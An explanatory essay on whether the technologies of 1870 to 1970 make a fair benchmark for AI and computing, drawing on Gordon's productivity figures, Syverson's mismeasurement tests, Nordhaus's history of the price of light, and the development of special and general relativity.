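# Is twentieth-century technological progress a fair benchmark for AI and computing?

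## What does judging AI by the twentieth century involve?

People often judge artificial intelligence (AI), and computing more broadly, against the technologies that changed daily life between the late nineteenth century and about 1970, such as electric power, the car, the aeroplane and antibiotics. Some conclude that software is a minor achievement by comparison. Others expect AI to bring as much change as that whole period did, only faster. Economists, investors and forecasters all make the comparison but often mean different things by it.

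The life of the aviator Charles Lindbergh illustrates how high a standard the older technologies set. In June 1927, a month after flying alone across the Atlantic, Lindbergh had dinner at the house of Orville Wright, who had made the first powered flight in 1903. In July 1969 he watched the launch of Apollo 11 to the Moon as the personal guest of its commander, Neil Armstrong. The journalist Wade Roush told this story in a 2019 *Scientific American* article, *Despite What You Might Think, Major Technological Changes Are Coming More Slowly*, to argue that progress has slowed since then, with computing power as the one notable exception.

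Computing has now had nearly as long since the Moon landing as it took to get there from the Wrights' first flight. Wang recounts in *Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation?* that Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, said an iPhone has as much computing power as was available at the time of the Apollo missions, and complained that people use it to throw angry birds at pigs. Since then the industry has also produced large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots. In The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025), Thiel credits them with passing the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Whether computing has progressed more or less than technology did between the Wrights' first flight and the Moon landing depends on what one counts.

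### Flying cars and 140 characters

The complaint about computing is best known as a slogan: "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters." (Twitter then limited a post to 140 characters.) The line belongs to Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture-capital firm, though people usually credit it to Thiel himself. *No Death, No Taxes*, Packer's 2011 New Yorker profile of Thiel, quotes it as the opening of the firm's online manifesto, and Fortune's *Peter Thiel's contrarian strategy* (2014) calls it the firm's tag line.

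Bruce Gibney's manifesto for Founders Fund, *What happened to the future?*, makes a milder argument than its slogan. Gibney criticized venture capital, which he thought had drifted in the late 1990s from funding "transformational" companies to funding ones that solved small or imaginary problems. He complained about the price of reaching orbit and the time it takes to cross the Atlantic. But he called the internet "one of the most revolutionary technologies ever developed", and thought that calling it exhausted was as silly as saying electricity had no further uses after the light bulb.

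Thiel is more critical of digital technology. He showed Packer an iPhone and said, "I don't consider this to be a technological breakthrough", then told him to compare it with the Apollo programme. He thought the internet was a net plus, but not a big one. He usually says, as Fortune also reports, that the world of bits has advanced enormously and the world of atoms much less. In December 2025 he told The Spectator that technology had slowed since the 1970s except in computers and a few related fields, and "maybe now AI".

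Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, put the complaint in economic terms in his book *The Great Stagnation*. In the core passage, which Yamamura quotes in *Systemic Slowdown*, Cowen writes that America had lived since the seventeenth century on "low-hanging fruit" (free land, immigrant labour, powerful new technologies) and is now "at a technological plateau". In *Innovation Is Doing Little for Incomes*, Cowen (2011) compared his life with that of his grandmother, who was born in 1905 and saw electricity, cars, flush toilets and antibiotics spread. Cowen, born in 1962, could point to little on that scale besides the personal computer and the smartphone. In his kitchen, Cowen told Solman for *The Great Stagnation*, a television report, that the sink, the oven and the stove were all common by the 1930s, and that he hardly used the microwave, which Solman had brought up.

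Neither man was the first to worry. Isegoria's *Peter Thiel Is Wrong About the Future* traces very similar fears to the 1960s. It cites the management writer Peter Drucker, who in 1967, two years before the Moon landing and in the middle of what Thiel remembers as the good times, was looking back to the years before 1913.

### Three uses of the century

When Thiel compares a phone with Apollo, he is using the twentieth century as a standard of merit that new technology either meets or doesn't. The comparison is fair, roughly, if it applies the same criteria to both sides and they are at comparable stages. The century's exceptional progress doesn't make it an unfair benchmark, as long as every technology is held to the same standard.

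Other people treat the century as a unit of measure, as when they predict that AI will fit a hundred years of progress into ten. A unit has to be a definite quantity that stays the same on both sides of the comparison. Suppose "progress" means growth in economic output. An economy that grows 2% a year ends a century about seven times as large as it began. To grow that much in a decade, it would have to grow about 22% a year. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) relays a talk in which Cowen argues that human bottlenecks will hold AI's effect to growth of about 2.5% instead of 2%. At that rate, the old century's growth would take about eighty years. These forecasts are comparable because both are about output. If "progress" means discoveries, nobody has a figure for how many make up a century's worth, and the prediction is unclear until someone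 says which ones count.

Forecasters use the century as a base rate, meaning they take how often, or how fast, something happened in past cases as the starting point for a guess about the next one. This is fair only if they choose the past cases without regard to how well they turned out and have some reason to think the future will resemble them. The twentieth century was exceptional, which is a serious problem for this use.

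Before powered flight, the physicist Tom Murphy wrote in *You Call this Progress?* (Do the Math, 2015), people could get perhaps tens of metres off the ground without a good chance of dying. By 1969 they had reached the Moon, some ten million times further, which is about a factor of ten per decade. Murphy calculates that at that pace people would have been twice as far out as Pluto by 2015, but they had not been back to the Moon since 1972. Anyone who took the base rate from the most impressive technology of the age, at the height of its success, would have been badly wrong. The pessimists run a similar risk when they extrapolate from a recent slowdown. A column on VoxEU, an economics site, answered Cowen and his fellow pessimist Robert Gordon by objecting that history is a bad guide to the future, and that objection applies to the slowdown as well.

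### Discovery, invention, improvement and diffusion

"Progress" covers four kinds of event, which the microwave oven in Cowen's kitchen illustrates. A scientific discovery is new knowledge of something that was already true, as when Heinrich Hertz showed by experiment in the late 1880s that electromagnetic waves exist. An invention is a new device or method, such as the microwave oven, which engineers invented just after the Second World War. An improvement makes a working thing cheaper, faster or better, as the first countertop model did in 1967. Diffusion is the spread of a working technology through households, firms and countries, which took decades more for the microwave oven.

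Hertz's result was also a foundational advance, meaning a discovery or invention that opens a new field of knowledge or a new range of technologies. Radio, television and radar all depend on it. The microwave oven was an invention but not a foundational advance, because it led to little besides ready meals. An incremental improvement is a gain in the cost, speed or quality of something that already works. The term describes a single step, and many such steps may add up to a large change or a small one.

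Economists call a technology general-purpose if people use it across the economy, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions among those who adopt it. Electric power meets all three conditions. Factories, homes and hospitals run on it, it became far cheaper, and it made washing machines and computers possible. The jet engine transformed long-distance travel but never spread through most other industries, so it fits the definition poorly. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025) classes digital tools as general-purpose and argues that incremental advances add up. If that is right, a technology can remake an economy without any single advance as great as relativity, and someone who ranks it by its best single advance will miss most of its importance.

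### What a comparison leaves unsaid

Anyone who compares AI with the twentieth century has made several choices, usually without announcing them.

The comparison depends on which technologies count. Murphy leaves out the internet, mobile phones and satellite navigation because each refined something that existed before his birth in 1970; GPS, for instance, refined an older radio navigation system called LORAN. Counting only new inventions is reasonable, but it would greatly shorten the list for Cowen's grandmother, since the car, the flush toilet and electric lighting all existed before 1905. She saw them spread into common use. Counting either invention or diffusion is defensible, but it is easy in conversation to count diffusion for the grandmother and invention for the grandson, which settles the result in advance.

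The choice of years matters as much. Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, uses the United States from 1870 to 1970, which he calls the "special century", and a period chosen for its speed will make most others look slow. Murphy instead imagines one person who sleeps from 1885 to 1950 and another who sleeps from 1950 to 2015. He thinks the first would obviously be more bewildered. The second would take a mobile phone for a kind of telephone and a computer for an interactive television. If the second sleep ran from 1961 to 2026, however, the sleeper would wake to a machine that answers questions in ordinary English. Murphy's verdict might well survive, but this is a harder case than the one he considered.

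AI can be compared with one earlier technology or with all of them together. No single technology of the special century would surpass all the others combined. In an interview for the Hoover Institution, Peter Robinson put to Thiel a history that ran from general relativity in 1916 to the Moon landing in 1969, and asked what had happened since. Thiel answered that in the late 1960s "technology" would have meant rockets, new medicines, the green revolution in agriculture and computers, whereas today it means information technology. His complaint is about breadth. Even if he is right that most fields have stalled while one has advanced quickly, we can't conclude from this whether that one field is a lesser achievement than electricity.

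People most easily overlook the choice of timing. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised it against Cowen in Solman's report. He said technologies tend to follow an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. He accused the stagnation camp of looking at mature technologies near the top of their curves and missing the ones just emerging. A technology's age also depends on when one starts counting. Lindbergh crossed the Atlantic 24 years after the Wrights' first flight. If AI began with the chatbots of 2022, the matching date is 2046. If it began with the research programmes of the 1950s, AI is already older than aviation was at the Moon landing, and the case for waiting to judge it is much weaker.

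### Choosing a measure

The remaining choice is what to measure, and different measures give different answers. Thiel, in *The End of the Future*, used travel speed, which rose for centuries and then fell when Concorde retired in 2003. That measure shows no progress from AI. Gibney pointed out that few technologies have ever improved as quickly as the processor, measured by the density of transistors on a chip, yet its effect on the productivity statistics was hard to find. Cowen relied partly on a count of innovations per person worldwide, which peaks in 1873. Yamamura objects that such a count gives a nineteenth-century advance the same value as a twentieth-century one, and that it makes little sense to divide by the number of people on Earth. A growing population can lower that ratio even while the number of innovations rises.

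Economists mostly avoid counting inventions and use total factor productivity, the growth in output left over after they subtract the growth in labour and capital. The usual starting point is a production function,

$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha},$$

where $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital (buildings, machines, software), $L$ is labour and $A$ is total factor productivity. The exponent $\alpha$ is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, on the assumption that competitive markets pay capital and labour what they add to output. In terms of annual growth rates, written $g$, this becomes

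$$g_A = g_Y - \alpha\, g_K - (1-\alpha)\, g_L.$$

Suppose output grows 3% in a year, capital 4% and hours of work 1%, and capital earns 30% of income. Capital then accounts for 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points of growth and labour for 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. That leaves 3 − 1.2 − 0.7 = 1.1 points for total factor productivity.

The leftover is only a rough measure of technical progress. It includes better management, errors in the data and anything else the two subtractions leave out. It can also miss a new technology that arrives as equipment. If a data-centre boom raises capital growth in the same economy from 4% to 5%, and output growth rises to 3.3%, the leftover is 3.3 − 1.5 − 0.7, which is still 1.1%, even though people have more output.

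Free or very cheap goods raise a different problem. The Cato Institute's *Book Review* of *The Great Stagnation* objects that the internet yields a large consumer surplus (the gap between what people would be willing to pay for something and what they do pay) that government statistics leave out. This is a good reason to distrust a low score for computing, but a weaker reason to think the comparison unfair, because the same statistics also undervalue older technologies. For example, output figures record only the price of a course of penicillin, even though it can save a life.

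## How fast did the twentieth century move?

Robert Gordon has made the most detailed case that technology used to change people's lives faster than it does now. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that some inventions matter far more than others, and that many of the most important ones appeared close together in the late nineteenth century. Americans spent the next several decades adopting them. By about 1970 most people had benefited from them, and growth slowed.

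MIT Technology Review's *Tech Slowdown Threatens the American Dream* (2016) reports that Thomas Edison tested the first practical light bulb, Karl Benz invented a workable internal-combustion engine, and David Edward Hughes sent a wireless signal over a few hundred metres, all within three months at the end of 1879. Gordon's full list of "Great Inventions" also includes the telephone, film, plastics, antibiotics, and the pipes that brought clean water into cities and took waste out.

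### American life from 1870 to 1940

In *The end of economic growth*, a book extract, Gordon (2016) describes working-class Americans of 1870 carrying water indoors in pails, warming it over a hearth and bathing in a tub in the kitchen, some only once a month. No American home had electric wiring in 1880. By 1940 nearly all urban homes had it, 94% had water and sewer pipes, more than 80% had an indoor flush toilet, 58% had central heating and 56% had a refrigerator. The country had 8,000 registered motor vehicles in 1900 and 26.8 million in 1930, about nine for every ten households.

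Gordon argues that since 1970, fast progress has continued mainly in entertainment, communications and information technology. American households and businesses spent only about 7% of gross domestic product (GDP, the market value of everything a country produces) on these in 2014. Food, clothing, housing and transport have changed much less.

Gordon also claims that many of the earlier gains could happen only once. American infant mortality was 22% in 1890 and later fell below 1%, while the share of Americans living in towns of at least 2,500 people rose from 24.9% in 1870 to 73.7% in 1970. Neither figure can change that much in the same direction again. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse or sailing ship to that of the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958. Airliners other than Concorde have flown at about that speed since.

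Gordon is right that changes like plumbing and electrification could happen only once, but the same is true of the major changes in any period. Railways replaced the stagecoach only once, and growth then sped up. He has shown that future progress must come from something else, but critics think he is too quick to judge whether such a source exists. Greenstein, reviewing *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* for Harvard Magazine, admires the history but thinks its evidence can't settle whether information technology will renew itself. The economist Daron Acemoglu similarly complained to MIT Technology Review that the book treats innovation like "manna from heaven". If Gordon can't explain where inventions come from, he has little basis for predicting that the important ones will stop.

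### Growth by period

Gordon (2016), in *Off Its Pinnacle*, measures progress by growth in total factor productivity, which he considers the best available sign of innovation. He calculates it by taking growth in labour productivity, or output per hour of work, and subtracting the contributions of better education and more equipment. He estimates that labour productivity grew 2.82% a year from 1920 to 1970, more than a percentage point faster than before or since. Education and equipment contributed about the same amount in each period, so faster growth in total factor productivity accounts for the difference.

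The table gives his growth rates for total factor productivity, as MIT Technology Review reports them from the book, and the total growth each would produce if it lasted fifty years.

| Period | Growth per year | Growth over fifty years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% | 155% |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57% | 33% |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03% | 67% |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40% | 22% |

The rates look close together, but they compound:

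$$1.0189^{50} \approx 2.55, \qquad 1.004^{50} \approx 1.22.$$

After fifty years at the fastest rate, the same labour and capital produce about 2.5 times as much as at the start, compared with about 1.2 times as much at the slowest rate.

Gordon credits computers and the internet with the revival in productivity growth from 1994 to 2004, when offices replaced typewriters, card catalogues and filing cabinets. He thinks most of that change was over by 2005. He forecast that labour productivity would grow by 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040, already allowing for further advances in AI and robotics. *The Productivity Mystery*, an online set of charts of US productivity, shows an upturn in 2024 and 2025, but its cause is still unclear and two years are too few to refute a 25-year forecast.

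### A century with several speeds

By Gordon's figures, productivity growth varied too much over the twentieth century to speak of a single pace. The figures also complicate his own account, because his special century begins in 1870 but fast growth began only after 1920. Labour productivity grew 1.8% a year from 1870 to 1920, hardly more than the 1.7% he finds after 1970. Americans who lived through the arrival of the telephone, the light bulb and the car therefore saw roughly the same productivity growth as those who lived through the arrival of the computer. Gordon argues that inventions take time to raise productivity, as electricity did in factories.

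That explanation is plausible, but it means the fastest invention and the fastest growth happened at different times. Many of the technologies the twentieth century is known for date from before 1900. The telephone dates from 1876, and Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in Manhattan in 1882. Homes acquired these technologies mostly between 1890 and 1940, and productivity grew fastest between 1920 and 1970. By then, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes in its review of the book, much of what was new built directly on earlier inventions. Air travel, for example, depended on the internal-combustion engine. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, goes further and says radical new technologies did not drive the productivity boom after the Second World War at all.

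The speed also depends on the country. Gordon (2018), in *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*, compares labour productivity growth in three regions between 1950 and 1970. Productivity grew 2.61% a year in the United States, 4.76% in Western Europe, and 6.71% in a group made up of Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. The faster regions were rebuilding after the war and adopting technology that Americans already had, so some of the fastest growth of the century came from diffusion rather than from more invention. All three regions have slowed since, to between 0.55% and 1.45% a year in 2006–2016, which makes a purely American explanation of the slowdown unlikely.

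Even for one country, estimates of productivity growth vary with the data. The Yale economist William Nordhaus, reviewing Gordon's book for The New York Review of Books, built a second series for American total factor productivity from other sources. It also shows growth slowing, from 1.7% a year in 1890–1970 to 1.0% in 1970–2014. But it rises more smoothly before 1970, without the surge that Gordon finds during the Great Depression and the Second World War. The slowdown after 1970 is therefore better established than exactly how fast productivity grew at its peak.

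The difference between growth rates matters most to people who use the century as a unit of progress. Over a hundred years, total factor productivity would rise by about 550% at Gordon's 1920–1970 rate and by about 49% at his 2004–2014 rate. Neither rate lasted a full century. Gordon (2014), in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, gives an average growth rate of 2.0% a year for GDP per person between 1891 and 2007.

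### Several industries at once

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, at first doubted that technological progress had stagnated, but changed his mind when he compared two fifty-year periods. Between 1970 and 2020 the world got computers and the internet. Between 1870 and 1920 it got an equal revolution in communications, with the telephone and radio, and four other advances: electric generators, motors and lighting; the internal-combustion engine, with the car and the aeroplane; synthetic fertiliser and the first plastics; and the germ theory of disease, with chlorinated water and new vaccines. Crawford thinks computing is as big as any one of these five, but not as big as all five together. But he told The Hub, a Canadian news site, that progress is still faster than at any time before the Industrial Revolution.

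A little arithmetic explains why breadth matters so much to an economy. Growth in the total is roughly the growth of each sector weighted by its share of output:

$$g \approx s_1 g_1 + s_2 g_2 + \dots + s_n g_n,$$

where $s_i$ is the share of sector $i$ and $g_i$ is its growth rate. Suppose one sector with 7% of output improves by 10% a year while everything else improves by 0.5%. The total grows by about 1.2%. Now suppose that several sectors with 60% of output improve by only 3% a year and the rest by 0.5%. The total grows by 2%, although no sector is doing anything as spectacular as the first one.

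The American figures fit the first pattern. According to a Cato Institute volume on the growth slowdown, the industries that produce information technology make up 2.5% of output but have accounted for most of the growth in total factor productivity since the 1970s. To account for even half of the 0.57% a year that Gordon finds for 1970–1994, these industries would need productivity growth of more than 11% a year. Computing could therefore be improving faster than any Victorian industry did while average productivity growth across the economy remains low.

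Crawford's count is less firm than this arithmetic. He treats the telephone and radio as one revolution, and the computer and the internet as another. Counting the microprocessor, the internet and the mobile phone separately, or adding gene sequencing, would change the score, and nobody has a neutral rule for where one revolution ends and the next begins. The weighted sum also treats sectors as separate, whereas a general-purpose technology raises growth in the sectors that adopt it. Still, only a very generous count would find changes in food, housing, transport and public health after 1970 that match those of the earlier period.

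### What price indices miss: the case of light

All these growth rates depend on official statistics, which have known faults. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing what people spend by a price index. If spending on a good rises 10% and its price rises 4%, they record about 6% more of it. The method works well for a good that stays the same. When a better good replaces it, they need to know how much of the price difference reflects quality, but they have often made no adjustment for quality.

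Nordhaus gives the example of lighting a room at 800 lumens (a candle gives about 13) for 50,000 hours. With incandescent bulbs, this takes about 50 bulbs, costing $50, and 3,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, costing $300. One LED bulb does the same job for $5 plus $30 of electricity, so the price of light has fallen by 90%, from $350 to $35. But when statisticians add the LED bulb to the price index, they "link" it in, which means they assume that a dollar buys as much light from the new bulb as from the old, so the fall in price doesn't show up in the index. If a household then spends a tenth as much for the same light, the statistics record a 90% drop in its lighting.

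Nordhaus had studied this problem since the 1990s, partly by experiment. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes how he burned 9 kg of wood, which lasted three hours, and measured the firelight with a light meter. He then filled a Roman lamp with sesame oil, and an eggcupful burned all day, more brightly than the wood. He combined such measurements with historical wages to calculate how long people had to work for a given quantity of light.

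HumanProgress, a website that collects long-run data, gives his results for 1,000 lumen-hours, about what a modern bulb produces in an hour. Prehistoric people needed 58 hours of work for that much light, mostly gathering wood. By 1800 it took 5.4 hours, by 1900 about 13 minutes, and by 1992 less than half a second. The work needed for the same light fell about 25-fold in the nineteenth century and about 1,800-fold from 1900 to 1992. Some of the fall is due to higher wages, since an hour's work in 1992 bought more of nearly everything. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* instead uses British prices adjusted for inflation, which fell 16,000-fold between the 1300s and 2023.

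Even within the twentieth century, light got cheaper at very different rates. By the BBC's figures, a 60-hour week of work in 1900 paid for ten days of continuous light from an electric bulb. By 1920 the same work paid for more than five months, at least a 15-fold increase. By 1990 it paid for ten years, roughly another 24-fold increase. Compact fluorescent bulbs then increased the amount fivefold in about two years. A forecaster would get a different base rate from each of these periods.

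The official record missed most of this. Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality*, found that traditional price indices had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century, or a little under 4% a year. Few goods have improved as much as light, so this error shouldn't be applied to the whole economy, but it shows that price indices can miss almost all of a very large gain.

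### Do free digital goods hide the growth?

If the statistics failed to capture the value of the light bulb, they may also miss much of the value of free internet services. Erik Brynjolfsson and others have argued that, for this reason, productivity growth since 2004 has been higher than measured.

Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, worked out how much would have to be missing. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, starts from the official figures for American business, in which labour productivity growth fell from 2.8% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3% in 2005–2015. Using a more cautious figure for the whole economy, he calculated that growth had lost 0.324% per quarter. Over the 43 quarters to the autumn of 2015 this compounds to

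$$1.00324^{43} \approx 1.15.$$

Without the slowdown, output would have been about 15% higher, or $2.7 trillion a year, which is $8,400 per American. For the slowdown to be only a measurement error, products introduced since 2004 would have to give each person that much unrecorded value, on top of the unrecorded benefits people already enjoyed in 2004.

Syverson then looked for the missing $2.7 trillion in published estimates of the internet's consumer surplus. Most estimates start from the price of broadband, because people need it to reach the free services. These estimates, updated to 2015, range from $17 billion to $132 billion. One of the lowest comes from work by Shane Greenstein, the economist who thinks Gordon underrates the internet.

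The most generous method counts time as well as money. Syverson assumed that people have 10.8 hours of leisure a day and value every hour at the average after-tax wage of $21.90. He added the value of this time to disposable income, which gave about $128,400 per person. Using the highest published estimate, he put the benefit of the internet at 3% of that total, or $3,850. He then multiplied by the number of people with broadband and subtracted the corresponding benefit for 2004 to get $842 billion, less than a third of what the slowdown cost.

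Syverson's other tests also suggest that unmeasured digital goods don't explain the slowdown. Productivity growth slowed in 29 of 30 advanced economies. If growth from digital goods were going unmeasured, the slowdown should have been larger in countries with more broadband or larger digital industries, but it wasn't. In the American industries that make digital products, recorded real output had reached about 1.6 times its 2004 level by 2015. For those industries to account for the missing output, the true figure would have to be about 4.8 times the 2004 level. National income did exceed recorded output, as it would if firms were paying workers to make products they gave away, but the gap opened in 1998, during the productivity boom, and came from profits rather than wages.

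Syverson didn't consider any one of these tests decisive. Together they make it very hard to believe that free goods account for most of the slowdown after 2004, though free goods may account for some of it. His figures stop in 2015, so they don't measure the value people now get from AI chatbots.

Gordon also argues that mismeasurement doesn't fit the timing of changes in American productivity growth, which fell after 1970, rose after 1996 and fell again after 2006. For mismeasurement to explain this pattern, the statistics would have had to get much worse, then much better, then much worse again. But statisticians' methods changed little over that time, and most of the changes were improvements.

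### Did the statistics miss more before 1970?

Measurement error affects the comparison only if it is larger in one period than in the other. Gordon's figure for annual total factor productivity growth is about 1.5 percentage points lower for 2004–2014 than for 1920–1970. For measurement error to account for the whole drop, the statistics would have to understate annual growth by 1.5 points more in the later period than in the earlier one. Gordon believes they understated it more in the earlier period, which would make the true slowdown larger than the official one.

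He has good reasons. Official statisticians had no consumer price index for cars until 1936, after most of the early improvement in cars. After the war they tracked the quality of new cars closely, and later they began adjusting for the quality of computers. The earlier inventions also brought large benefits that were free or nearly free. Radio and television programmes were free, much as YouTube is now. Running water saved people from carrying pails, but GDP included only the water bill.

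Health is probably the largest omission. Measured living standards are based on yearly consumption, so they don't rise at all if people live to seventy instead of fifty but consume the same amount each year. Nordhaus reports that several studies have tried to add the value of better health to the usual figures. They find that it raises growth sharply over the whole century, and that it added more in Gordon's special century than before or after.

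Gordon's comparison is less careful than this. He writes that the unmeasured value of electric light, washing machines, motor cars, running water, central heating and the conquest of infectious disease would "surely outweigh" that of the free internet services of 2006 to 2016. No doubt it would, but he is comparing a hundred years of inventions with ten. A fair test would compare how much value each period's statistics missed per year, which he doesn't calculate. The evidence on health makes it likely that the earlier period's figure would still be larger, but nobody has shown by how much.

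### Joel Mokyr's reply

Joel Mokyr, Gordon's colleague at Northwestern, is the best-known optimist among economic historians. Syverson lists him among those who think that mismeasurement explains much of the recent slowdown, but his larger disagreement with Gordon is about the future. In a 2018 paper published alongside Gordon's, Mokyr argued that scientific knowledge is improving rapidly, and that the resulting breakthroughs "have the potential to change life in the foreseeable future" as much as technology had in the century and a half since the American Civil War. He pointed particularly to molecular biology, new materials and renewable energy.

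Gordon answered that fitting 150 years of change into the foreseeable future, which he took to mean fifty years, would require productivity to grow about 6% a year, compared with about 2% since 1865. His arithmetic is correct, since 2% for 150 years and 6% for fifty both multiply productivity by a little under twenty. Among the advanced economies he compared, only the East Asian group has grown that fast, between 1950 and 1970, when it was catching up. Gordon denied having claimed that everything important was already invented. He noted that American patents increased by 27.9% between 2006 and 2016 while productivity growth fell, and concluded that inventors were busy but their work was having less effect.

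Gordon's calculation tests a stronger claim than Mokyr's. Mokyr wrote about changes to life and did not specify fifty years, while Gordon tested a claim about productivity growth. Gordon insists that productivity statistics missed much of what was best about 1870 to 1970, above all the fall in infant deaths, yet he sets aside molecular biology because he doubts it will raise productivity much. If he counts longer lives as progress for the earlier century, he has to count them for the next one too. A treatment that gave everyone ten more healthy years might barely change the productivity measure he used against Mokyr.

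## Were relativity, electrification and flight sudden breakthroughs?

Relativity, electric power and flight each took decades to develop. Each history includes at least one real leap, but most of the work was slower. People who compare AI with the twentieth century tend to picture each as a sudden leap. They more often have famous achievements in mind, especially these three, than productivity statistics, which combine the effects of thousands of inventions.

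### Special relativity before Einstein

Relativity is a theory, while electrification and flight are technologies. Special relativity (1905) describes space and time for observers moving at constant speed relative to one another, and general relativity (1915) describes gravity.

The problem behind special relativity came from electromagnetism. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell found equations for electric and magnetic fields which imply that light is an electromagnetic wave with a speed of

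$$c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mu_0\varepsilon_0}},$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are magnetic and electric constants that experimenters can measure. Most physicists assumed that this was the speed of light through an invisible medium, the ether, and that the Earth moved through the ether at about 30 km per second. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light, sent the halves along perpendicular arms and recombined them. Motion through the ether should have shifted the resulting pattern by several tenths of a fringe as they turned the apparatus. They found nothing close to that.

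The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz tried to save the ether. He and George FitzGerald proposed that objects shrink slightly in the direction they are moving. At the Earth's speed the shrinkage is about five parts in a billion, or 6 cm across the whole planet, which is just enough to hide the effect. In 1895 Lorentz added an adjusted time for moving systems, which he called "local time". By 1904 he had essentially the following equations, and the French mathematician Henri Poincaré put them in their modern form the next year:

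$$x' = \gamma\,(x - vt), \qquad t' = \gamma\left(t - \frac{vx}{c^2}\right), \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}.$$

The Lorentz transformations convert the position $x$ and time $t$ of an event into the values $x'$ and $t'$ for a system moving at speed $v$. Students of special relativity still learn them by that name.

Poincaré also had other parts of the theory before Albert Einstein's paper came out. *Henri Poincare Saint Louis Lecture of 1904* (2026) describes how he discussed Lorentz's local time and contraction in September 1904, along with the challenge that the principle of relativity posed for physics. In *Poincaré and Special Relativity*, Adlam (2011) credits him with that principle, the correct transformations, the rule for combining velocities, and a method of synchronizing clocks that matches Einstein's.

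But Poincaré kept the ether. Adlam argues that he treated the transformations as a calculating device, which turned a real moving object into an imaginary one at rest, and that he still needed a special force to explain why objects contract. Einstein assumed that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion and that all these observers measure the same speed of light. He derived the transformations from these assumptions, so $t'$ was the time a moving clock shows. The two theories make almost the same predictions, and Adlam reports that small changes to the older one would make them identical, so Einstein's leap was in working out what the equations meant.

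Historians still disagree about how large a leap that was. *Convergences and Divergences* (2025) describes a recent book by Ginoux that gives Poincaré priority because he had the mathematics first. Giacomini (2025), in *Lorentz, Poincaré, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity*, calls the theory the "crystallization" of a wider change in physics. He points out that the university library in Bern, where Einstein lived, subscribed to a journal that summarized Lorentz's 1904 paper. Einstein may therefore have known of the paper, but this isn't evidence that he read it. Adlam has the better argument about priority, since a physical theory has to include what its symbols stand for. Even so, most of the mathematics existed before Einstein published. Einstein recalled that the solution came to him suddenly, after seven years of fruitless thought.

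### Einstein's route to general relativity

General relativity looks more like a lone leap, because no experiment had shown that a new theory of gravity was needed. In *LLMs can't jump*, a paper on whether language models could make such a discovery, Zahavy (2026) notes that physicists had little reason to doubt Newton's theory. Experimenters had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all bodies equally. The one known discrepancy was in Mercury's orbit, which differed from the theory's prediction by 43 seconds of arc per century, and astronomers attributed it to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan.

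Einstein started in 1907 from the idea that acceleration mimics gravity. By 1912 he had realized that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces, and he asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician in Zurich, for help. A notebook from that winter survives. In it Einstein wrote down equations very close to the right ones, and then rejected them. They were

$$R_{im} = -\kappa\, T_{im}.$$

Here $T_{im}$ stands for the energy and momentum of matter, and $\kappa$ is a constant proportional to Newton's constant of gravity. $R_{im}$ is one part of the Ricci tensor, $G_{im}$, which describes the curvature of spacetime. The final equations of November 1915 are

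$$G_{im} = -\kappa\left(T_{im} - \tfrac{1}{2}\, g_{im}\, T\right),$$

where $g_{im}$ determines distances and times, and $T$ is a single quantity calculated from $T_{im}$. Einstein was missing the rest of the Ricci tensor and one extra term. Another page of the notebook has a simplified candidate that looks even more like the final version, according to *Einstein's 1912-1913 struggles with Gravitation Theory* (2012).

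Janssen and Renn explain in *Arch and scaffold* (2015) that Einstein rejected the equations because he mistook a choice of coordinates for a permanent part of the theory. Physicists can describe one spacetime with many coordinate systems, much as mapmakers can draw one Earth with many projections. To check that his equations agreed with Newton's when gravity is weak, Einstein chose coordinates in which the unwanted terms vanish. A physicist today would make that choice for a single calculation and choose differently for the next, but Einstein thought it had to hold throughout. He also wanted the theory to hold in a rotating frame, so that he could treat the forces felt there as gravity. The full equations do hold there, but the shortened ones don't, so he gave the equations up. Zahavy blames a simpler mistake, a belief that the equations didn't reproduce Newton's law. The notebook is evidence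 against this, because in it Einstein imposed the same condition on the coordinates that he used in 1915 to show that the equations do reproduce Newton's law.

In June 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published a different theory, with equations designed to avoid these difficulties. Einstein defended it for two years. In September 1915 he found that it too failed for rotation, and in October he found a flaw in his proof that its equations were the only ones possible. On 4 November he presented the equations from the notebook, and he corrected them twice in the next three weeks. Between the two corrections, he accounted for Mercury's missing 43 seconds of arc.

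Einstein was hurrying partly because he had a rival, the mathematician David Hilbert, who had heard him lecture on the 1913 theory that summer. Hilbert presented his own equations five days before Einstein's last paper, but page proofs that surfaced in the 1990s show that Hilbert's theory was then still closer to Einstein's 1913 theory than to his final one.

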